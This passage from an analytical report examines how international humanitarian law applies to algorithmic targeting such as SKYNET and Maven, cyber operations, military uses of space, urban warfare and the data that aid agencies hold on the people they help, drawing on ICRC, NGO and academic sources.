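In the slides, the highest-scoring phone among those that travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. US intelligence already had him on a watch list as a member of Al-Qaeda. Zaidan "absolutely" denied this to The Intercept, which found nothing in the slides to explain the label. His job could explain the score, since a reporter who covers Al-Qaeda may well travel and make calls much as its couriers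 do.

### From a list to a lawful target

Nobody outside the US government knows whether a SKYNET score ever led to a strike. The NSA declined to say how it used the results. Its former director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but his remark was not specific to SKYNET. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considered it much more likely that such analysis was one of several sources that analysts and commanders used.

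Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises an Ars Technica article in which the data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the software. Ball's criticism is a good reason to distrust the reported error rates, but it is not evidence for the deaths in the headline because it does not link the software's scores to particular strikes.

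The number of innocent people left on the list depends on what analysts do after the software produces it. Suppose they check every phone on the shorter list against an independent source, such as an informant or a recorded conversation, and the check clears 99% of the innocent and keeps 90% of the couriers. That would leave 44 innocent phones and 45 couriers' phones. The same check on the longer list would leave 990 innocent phones and the same 45 couriers' phones. SKYNET might therefore have been useful for deciding whom to investigate, but using its output as a list of people to kill would have been indefensible. The check also has to be independent, because a drone crew that watches a man make the overnight trip that produced his score learns nothing new about him.

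Even a confirmed courier isn't automatically a lawful target. Protocol I defines civilians as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces, and Farrés points out that this gives programmers no pattern of civilian behaviour to work with. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, this requires an act that is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly and is meant to help one side against the other. In Farrés's example, driving a truck full of ammunition to a firing position counts as direct participation, but driving it from a factory to a port far from the fighting does not. A courier carrying orders for an ambush might produce the same phone records as one carrying a family letter.

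Farrés thought AI could not handle this kind of context at all. That claim is now outdated, since current models can combine maps, messages and video and might well tell the two truck journeys apart. Her other objections remain more convincing. Software still needs reliable examples to learn from, and confirmed ones were scarce. Its designers also need to know, for instance, that civilians in some regions carry guns to protect themselves.

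Protocol I establishes the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The edition of the US Law of War Manual that Just Security quoted said that customary law contains no such presumption, but the Pentagon has since revised the passage. The ICRC acknowledged that states had hardly addressed the matter for civil wars. No rule sets a required percentage of certainty, but a one-in-89 chance must be too low under any interpretation.

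Just Security also argued that IHL gives no particular reason to treat a program's output differently from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong. That seems right, but an informant names only a few people and an officer can question him, whereas SKYNET scored tens of millions of phones at once. Just Security's own concern was that if an army devotes a lot of money and attention to finding targets and very little to confirming who is a civilian, its intelligence will contain far more reasons to attack than to hold back.

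### The ICRC's paper and the military case

The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict: A human-centred approach* sets out the organisation's position at the time of the Round Table. The original is dated 6 June 2019, and the ICRC's journal later reprinted it with references up to July 2020. The paper covers robots, cyber operations and propaganda, but describes decision-making as perhaps the broadest and most far-reaching use of AI in war.

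The ICRC does not oppose the technology as such, and it accepts the main military argument that faster and wider analysis of information may help people make better decisions, comply with the law and reduce the danger to civilians. For example, software that compares this week's satellite image with last year's might show that families have moved into an empty barracks. According to Farrés, a commander who is already convinced that a man is a fighter tends to notice only the clues that fit, and a recommendation from a system built by many specialists could counter that bias. The system could also reinforce the bias if it was trained on data that reflected the same suspicions.

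The ICRC, however, points to several technical problems. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from data, so even its developers may not know what it has learned, and it may respond differently to the same situation on different occasions. These problems get worse if the system keeps learning after deployment, as with Moyes's changing target profiles. Many systems also can't show how they reached a result, so an officer who sees "87% hostile" on a screen can't tell whether the figure is based on a rifle or a walking stick.

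Image recognition can fail in ways no person would. The ICRC cites researchers who tricked a program into classifying a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. In war, an enemy will also try to fool the software, perhaps by making a military vehicle look like an ambulance or the reverse, so accuracy in the laboratory is a poor guide to accuracy in battle. The ICRC asks for rigorous testing under realistic conditions before anyone uses these systems.

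The paper lists bias mainly as a problem of scarce and unrepresentative data. In *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) argued that bias is likely to take subtler and more complex forms than the policy debate assumes, and that it especially threatens compliance with the duty of precautions. For example, a program that learned to count people from footage of men in streets might miss women indoors. A planner who took the precaution of attacking when the program counted the fewest people in a house could then bomb it with the family at home.

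The ICRC wants systems to inform people at "human speed" instead of accelerating decisions beyond anyone's ability to intervene. Militaries respond that a slow decision can also kill civilians, for example when a rocket crew fires again before anyone has approved a strike on it. Both can be true, and much depends on what a commander does with the time saved. If software cuts the search for a target from ten hours to one, the staff could spend the other nine checking who lives next door or finding nine more targets. A commander under pressure to keep up the pace of attacks has an obvious reason to choose more targets.

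The paper recommends keeping human control and judgement in any task that may seriously affect people's lives, including detention. The Pentagon applied its standard of appropriate judgement to AI in early 2020, and France's defence ministry promised to maintain sufficient human control. Both standards are as open-ended as the American one for autonomous weapons. The ICRC admitted that general principles may need more specific rules for particular uses.

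### When approval amounts to judgement

The ICRC said that a human presence is not enough, because people tend to trust a machine too much ("automation bias") and to pass responsibility to it (the "moral buffer"). In the Graduate Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rules of Warfare* (2019), Farrés illustrated automation bias by saying that most people have followed a Google Maps route while suspecting there was a better one.

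Later work has concentrated on this problem. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, proposed constraints on how militaries design and use decision-support systems, to preserve human judgement in legal decisions about force. SIPRI (2025) distinguished the concern that users may be unable to foresee and control an autonomous weapon's effects from the concern that a person who relies too heavily on a decision-support system becomes a "passive approver" of its recommendations.

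It is hard to tell an officer who checks a system's recommendations carefully from one who approves them passively, because their decisions are usually the same. If the system is right 95 times in 100, the careful officer will approve about 95 recommendations and the passive one will approve all 100. A military could measure the difference by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many its officers catch. It could also ask whether an officer had time to look at the evidence, had access to anything besides the system's own output, and could refuse without having to justify it to a superior. An officer who lacked all three was exercising very little judgement, even if the procedure required human approval.

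Campaigners have concluded that states need new rules. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Article 36 calls for rules that would stop AI from serving as the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions and make states disclose which targeting functions they use and the harm that results. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Human Rights Watch called in June 2026 for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until rules and safeguards exist. Article 36's wording would still allow a SKYNET score to prompt an investigation. It is less clear whether the moratorium would, since investigators might find plenty of other evidence against someone they would never have looked at without the score. The word "primary" also weakens Article 36's proposal, because in a process with many contributors a government can nearly always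 point to something else it relied on.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, made these questions much less theoretical. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the US company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many teams can work at once and planners may prepare targets months ahead.

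One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

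Palantir's denial and the officials' account may be compatible. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old record that wrongly lists a building as military. In that case, whoever should have checked the record against recent information would be responsible for the failure. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target would apply as it would to a paper list. A person can also make the final decision without examining anything, so Amodei's point about that decision establishes little. To tell what went wrong, investigators would need to know how old the imagery was, what Maven displayed about the building, who received the warnings, and how long the person who approved the strike spent on it.

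## Cyber operations, outer space, cities and humanitarian data

### When disabling a computer counts as an attack

Session 2 was on cyber operations, which are harder to classify as attacks than an air strike on a building because a computer can stop working without physical damage. Marina Krotofil of BASF was to speak on possible casualties, Camille Faure of the French defence ministry's legal department on military uses, and Laurent Gisel of the ICRC on whether the existing rules are sufficient.

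Suppose an army breaks into the computers of a passenger railway that carries no troops or military supplies and freezes the signals for three days. The trains stop safely and nobody gets hurt. The rules of distinction and proportionality restrict "attacks", which Protocol I defines as acts of violence. Freezing the signals is illegal if it counts as an attack, because the railway is a civilian object, but otherwise those two rules do not prohibit it.

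Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that disables its target without physically damaging it can be an attack. Denmark, Israel and Peru consider only physical damage relevant, according to *Scenario 28*, a legal case study from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Bolivia, Ecuador, France, Germany, Guatemala, Japan and New Zealand accept that such an operation can be an attack. The ICRC also counts disabling a computer as an attack, whether the attacker uses a bomb or code.

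France published its position in September 2019, the month of the Round Table. Its defence ministry said that a cyber operation is an attack if the target can no longer provide its service. If the effects are temporary, the operation is an attack only if the victim also has to act to restore the system, for example by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. In the railway case, France would call the operation an attack if engineers had to rebuild the signalling system, but might not if the intruders released it on the fourth day.

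The narrow definition stays closer to the word "violence" and avoids treating every jammed radio as an attack. But it has the odd result that an army could not blow up one civilian signal box but could switch them all off. This gap in protection is smaller for hospitals, because armies must respect and protect medical services in all their operations. Cutting the power to patients on ventilators would also generally count as an attack under the narrow definition, because their deaths would be foreseeable.

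Deleting data raises a separate problem because the computers still work after intruders erase a country's pension records. Protocol I protects civilian "objects", and the ICRC's 1987 commentary described an object as something visible and tangible. Israel holds that data are not objects. France said in 2019 that the principle of distinction protects the content of civilian data, such as bank and medical records. The ICRC argues that people should not lose protection because an office has replaced its paper files with digital ones. That argument is persuasive for pension records, but a rule covering all data would also make deleting a single social media post an attack, so supporters of protection still have to say which data it should cover.

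It is uncertain how much harm cyber operations would do in armed conflict, because most of the known ones took place outside it. In November 2018 the ICRC asked security experts to use those cases to assess the potential harm. Gisel and Olejnik report in *The Potential Human Cost of Cyber Operations* that the experts were most worried about health care, where hospitals had connected more and more devices without improving their security to match. Power grids have several sources of supply, which limits the damage from losing one part, but a hospital may depend on that part. Physical destruction was rarer, but it had happened at an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant in 2010 and a German steel mill in 2014. The experts thought a serious failure of the internet's core services unlikely.

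Olejnik wrote afterwards that participants had identified nobody who had attacked health care intending to kill. But investigators seldom examined incidents thoroughly, so a death from a sabotaged medical device could have been mistaken for a malfunction. The report also describes a danger of escalation. Spying and sabotage begin with the same kind of break-in, so a government that finds intruders in its power grid may assume they plan sabotage and retaliate against what was only espionage.

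Two speakers in Session 8 represented efforts to deal with these problems outside the treaties. Kaja Ciglic worked on digital diplomacy at Microsoft, which called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017 and helped launch the Cybersecurity Tech Accord in 2018. Members of the accord promise not to help governments mount cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses. Their promises do not bind armies, but companies own and repair many of the systems that armies would target. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, a Brazilian ambassador, chaired a UN expert group on how states should behave in cyberspace, which is separate from the UN group on autonomous weapons. In its 2021 report, the cyberspace group noted that IHL applies in armed conflict and called for more study of how and when its principles apply to cyber operations, but did not define an attack.

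### Satellites that civilians and armies share

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The hackers did not touch the satellite itself, but operators in Germany lost remote access to about 5,800 wind turbines. Session 5 had discussed this kind of target, a satellite system that serves both civilians and soldiers.

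Lieutenant Colonel Simone Davis of the US Air Force was to describe the military uses of space, and Captain Jérémie Ayadi of France's joint space command was to give a European view. Elina Morozova of Intersputnik, an intergovernmental satellite organisation, was to cover the limits in space law, and Liang Jie of China's National Defence University was to cover IHL. *Future Perspectives of International Humanitarian Law Application to State Activities in Space* (Bohdan, 2020) cites the papers that Morozova and Liang gave in Sanremo, so some of their points are available second-hand.

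Space law restricts weapons less than its language suggests. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and military bases from the Moon, but it does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. Morozova and Liang both discussed whether "peaceful purposes" in the treaty means "non-military" or merely "non-aggressive". States have flown spy satellites since the early years of spaceflight, which favours the second reading. IHL treaties do not name space as a place of war, but Berrang (2023) argues in *How would IHL apply to hostilities in outer space* that this does not stop the law from applying there.

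An attacker must first find out what a satellite does. Morozova recommended consulting the public register of space objects, but noted that states have discretion in how they describe a satellite's function, so an entry may reveal little. According to Bohdan, Morozova regarded registering a purely military satellite as civilian as perfidy. That seems too broad, because a false entry does not by itself kill, injure or capture anyone. Liang's paper, according to Bohdan, treated an astronaut operating a military space object as a combatant whom the enemy may attack.

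An army might rent two of a communications satellite's twenty channels to control its drones. *The Application of the IHL Distinction Principle in Space* proposes a principle of "absorption", under which the military use prevails and the whole satellite becomes a target. Bohdan's paper is less consistent. It rules out attacks on objects that a neutral state shares, and on stations with mixed uses, but later allows attacks on dual-use satellites when the military advantage outweighs the harm to civilians. The absorption view fits the general law better, since a bridge that carries both tanks and buses can also be a military objective. It only settles whether the satellite can be a target, and the attack must still be proportionate.

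A proportionality assessment counts civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. If the whole satellite is a military objective, the loss of its eighteen civilian channels is arguably not damage to a civilian object. The death of a patient because an ambulance could not get directions does count, provided the attacker could expect it. Bohdan would also consider whether losing a satellite that monitors farmland might cause a famine, but admits that such reasoning contains too many "mays". The longer the chain of events, the harder it is to say what a commander should have expected. The ICRC's *Pathways to reduce the human cost of military space operations* (2023) warns that the large number of dual-use systems puts the civilian services that depend on them at high risk.

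Precautions may matter more than proportionality here. The attacker could jam the two military channels or strike the army's control station on the ground, and should do so if that would achieve a similar advantage with less harm. But whether jamming counts as an attack is uncertain. *Humanity on the final frontier* lists the lack of agreement on what counts as an attack in space among the main difficulties for military lawyers. Cyber operations raise a similar problem.

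A missile that destroys a satellite also leaves debris. Acebo's *The Outer Limits* reports that India produced 400 pieces when it destroyed one of its own satellites on 27 March 2019. NASA's administrator said the test endangered the International Space Station. Suppose, for illustration, that each piece had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of hitting a working civilian satellite. The chance of at least one collision would be 0.4% in the first year, but about 10% over 25 years if the debris stayed up that long. Debris from higher targets stays up longer, so the target's altitude greatly affects the total risk. An attacker who considered only the first week would find almost no risk, but the proportionality rule sets no time limit, so collisions expected years later should count.

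Bohdan argued that deliberately creating debris already violates the ban on widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Bohdan cites a reading under which such damage must cover several hundred square kilometres and last more than ten years. An area threshold designed for forests and farmland has little meaning in orbit, and debris from a satellite in low orbit may burn up within months, so the ban probably covers only some strikes on satellites.

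NATO recognised space as an operational domain in November 2019, two months after Sanremo, according to Pobjie's *Outer Space, Military Uses of*. In 2022 the UN General Assembly called on states not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, but the resolution is not binding and does not cover attacks in war. In *Use of Armed Force in Outer Space* (2026), Simonen still found that the limits of acceptable behaviour needed urgent clarification.

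### Precise weapons in cities

In Session 6, Lieutenant Colonel Xavier Labarrière of NATO was to predict what urban warfare would look like in 2035. An Australian expert meeting the year before, recorded in *Emerging military technologies applied to urban warfare* (2019), had considered cyber capabilities, robots and technologies that modify soldiers' bodies. Brigadier General Susan Escallier of the US Army was to discuss "active" precautions by the attacker and "passive" precautions by the defender, who must keep civilians away from military targets as far as feasible. John Amble of the Modern War Institute at West Point was to cover the risks and what more states should do to avoid civilian casualties.

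Suppose a mortar team is firing from the courtyard of a block of flats. One army has a drone that can watch the courtyard for an hour, and another has a map and binoculars. Both must take feasible precautions, but much more is feasible for the army with the drone. If it has time to look and doesn't, it breaks the rule, while the other army might lawfully fire on the same information. Better sensors therefore raise what the law requires in practice, although the wording of the rule stays the same.

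This doesn't mean a state must buy precise weapons or use them every time. A commander with four guided shells may reasonably save them for targets next to a hospital. But a commander who has plenty and chooses an unguided shell for the courtyard because it is cheaper would have trouble defending the choice. Defenders can also use technology, for instance by sending evacuation warnings to every phone in a district, so their duty to take passive precautions grows in the same way.

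The ICRC's *New technologies of warfare*, part of its 2019 report on contemporary conflicts, says that more precise weapons can help protect civilians, but that new means of warfare can also bring new risks. The US-led coalition relied heavily on guided bombs, along with a great deal of ordinary artillery, when it drove Islamic State from the Syrian city of Raqqa in 2017. In April 2019 Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars concluded that the coalition had killed more than 1,600 civilians there, about ten times as many as it had admitted by then. Unguided bombing might have killed far more, so the death toll doesn't show that precise weapons made things worse. But Raqqa does show that a guided bomb doesn't protect a family sheltering in a basement if the people aiming it don't know the family is there.

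Precision can also increase the number of attacks. Suppose a commander has ten possible targets. With a crude weapon, the commander would strike two of them, with four expected civilian deaths per strike, and refuse the other eight as too dangerous. A more precise weapon cuts the expected deaths to one per strike, so all ten targets become acceptable and the expected total rises from eight deaths to ten. Proportionality applies to each attack separately, so it would not necessarily prevent this increase.

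The organisers returned to urban warfare with the 43rd Round Table, held as a series of webinars between 9 September and 7 October 2020. According to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, the speakers examined recent operations, the effects on civilians and the choice of weapons in cities. In November 2022 more than 80 states endorsed a political declaration in Dublin, promising to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas when their use may be expected to harm civilians. The declaration is not a treaty. It covers guided as well as unguided weapons, so a state cannot meet its commitment through greater accuracy alone.

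### How aid data can expose the people who receive it

Session 7 concerned what happens to civilians' data once an aid agency has it. Hovig Etyemezian, head of innovation at the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), was to describe what the technology makes possible. Alexandrine Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International and Martin Stanley Searle of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore were to discuss its dangers. Both had written about those dangers the year before.

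The main worry was metadata, the information around a message or payment, such as who sent it, when and from where. *The Humanitarian Metadata Problem* (Pirlot de Corbion, Hosein and colleagues, 2018) compares it to what a postal clerk learns from the outside of a parcel. End-to-end encryption hides the contents of a message, but the company that carries it may still see who is writing to whom. According to the ICRC's *Digital trails could endanger people receiving humanitarian aid*, an observer with metadata from enough messages can work out when someone sleeps, where they travel and whom they contact most.

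Cash aid shows how this could endanger someone. Agencies handed out $2.8 billion in cash and vouchers in 2016, 40% more than the year before. Suppose an agency sends money by phone to 5,000 families who have fled their homes, nearly all from a minority that the government persecutes:

1. Each recipient shows an identity document to register a SIM card, so the phone company has a name to match the number.
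2. The agency sends the money, and an unencrypted text message confirms the amount.
3. The recipient collects it at a shop, and the company records the time and place.
4. Relatives send each other small sums, which shows who belongs to whose family.
5. The government obtains the records, either because the law obliges the company to share them or because the company wants to please it.

The government now has what the report calls an indirect census of the minority, including its members' whereabouts, without having read any private messages. Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues suggest enrolling a wider range of people. If the agency added 5,000 families from other groups, a name on the list would identify the minority less reliably. But this would cost money that the agency may need for the people in most danger, and the records would still contain the payment locations.

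Registration creates a longer-lasting risk. Refugees often give fingerprints and iris scans, as Privacy International's *"Do no harm" in the digital age* points out, which they cannot change as they could a phone number. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh and UNHCR had jointly collected data on Rohingya refugees, and that Bangladesh had passed it to Myanmar, the country the refugees had fled, to check who could return. UNHCR said it had asked for the refugees' consent, but many of those Human Rights Watch interviewed said they had not known where their data would go.

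Legal protection for the data depends on who holds it. IHL requires the parties to a conflict to respect relief workers and let impartial aid through, but its treaties have no specific rule for aid recipients' data. The ICRC has a privilege against being forced to disclose confidential information, but the phone companies and banks that deliver its payments do not, so a government can seek the data from them instead. Agencies can try to negotiate how much data their partners collect and how long they keep it. Government rules can sometimes be changed too. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, agencies persuaded the government and central bank to relax identity checks for small transfers.

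Searle (2018) saw a danger to aid agencies themselves, because better technology gives them information that armies want and makes that information easier to steal. Searle called this a "capability/vulnerability paradox". A drone map that helps an agency find displaced families could help a militia find them too. If a warring party suspects that aid workers are a source of intelligence, it may shut them out. Searle gave the example of Save the Children, which Pakistan expelled over a vaccination programme that US intelligence had used in its search for Osama bin Laden. The charity denied any involvement, but suspicion was enough for it to lose access.

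Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues mainly wanted agencies to find out who can see which metadata, and for how long. In an earlier article, Searle (2017) accepted that agencies might have to discard useful data when they could not protect it. The two approaches are compatible, but discarding data is harder to accept, because a list that endangers people if stolen may also show an agency that it has missed a village.

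In January 2022 the ICRC announced that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, among them detainees and families separated by war. The ICRC had to assume the intruders had copied the records. Under most views, copying data is espionage, and even France's broad definition of an attack would not cover it, because the servers still worked. Proposals to protect civilian data as an "object" would therefore help more against deletion than against theft, though theft is the greater danger for someone in hiding.
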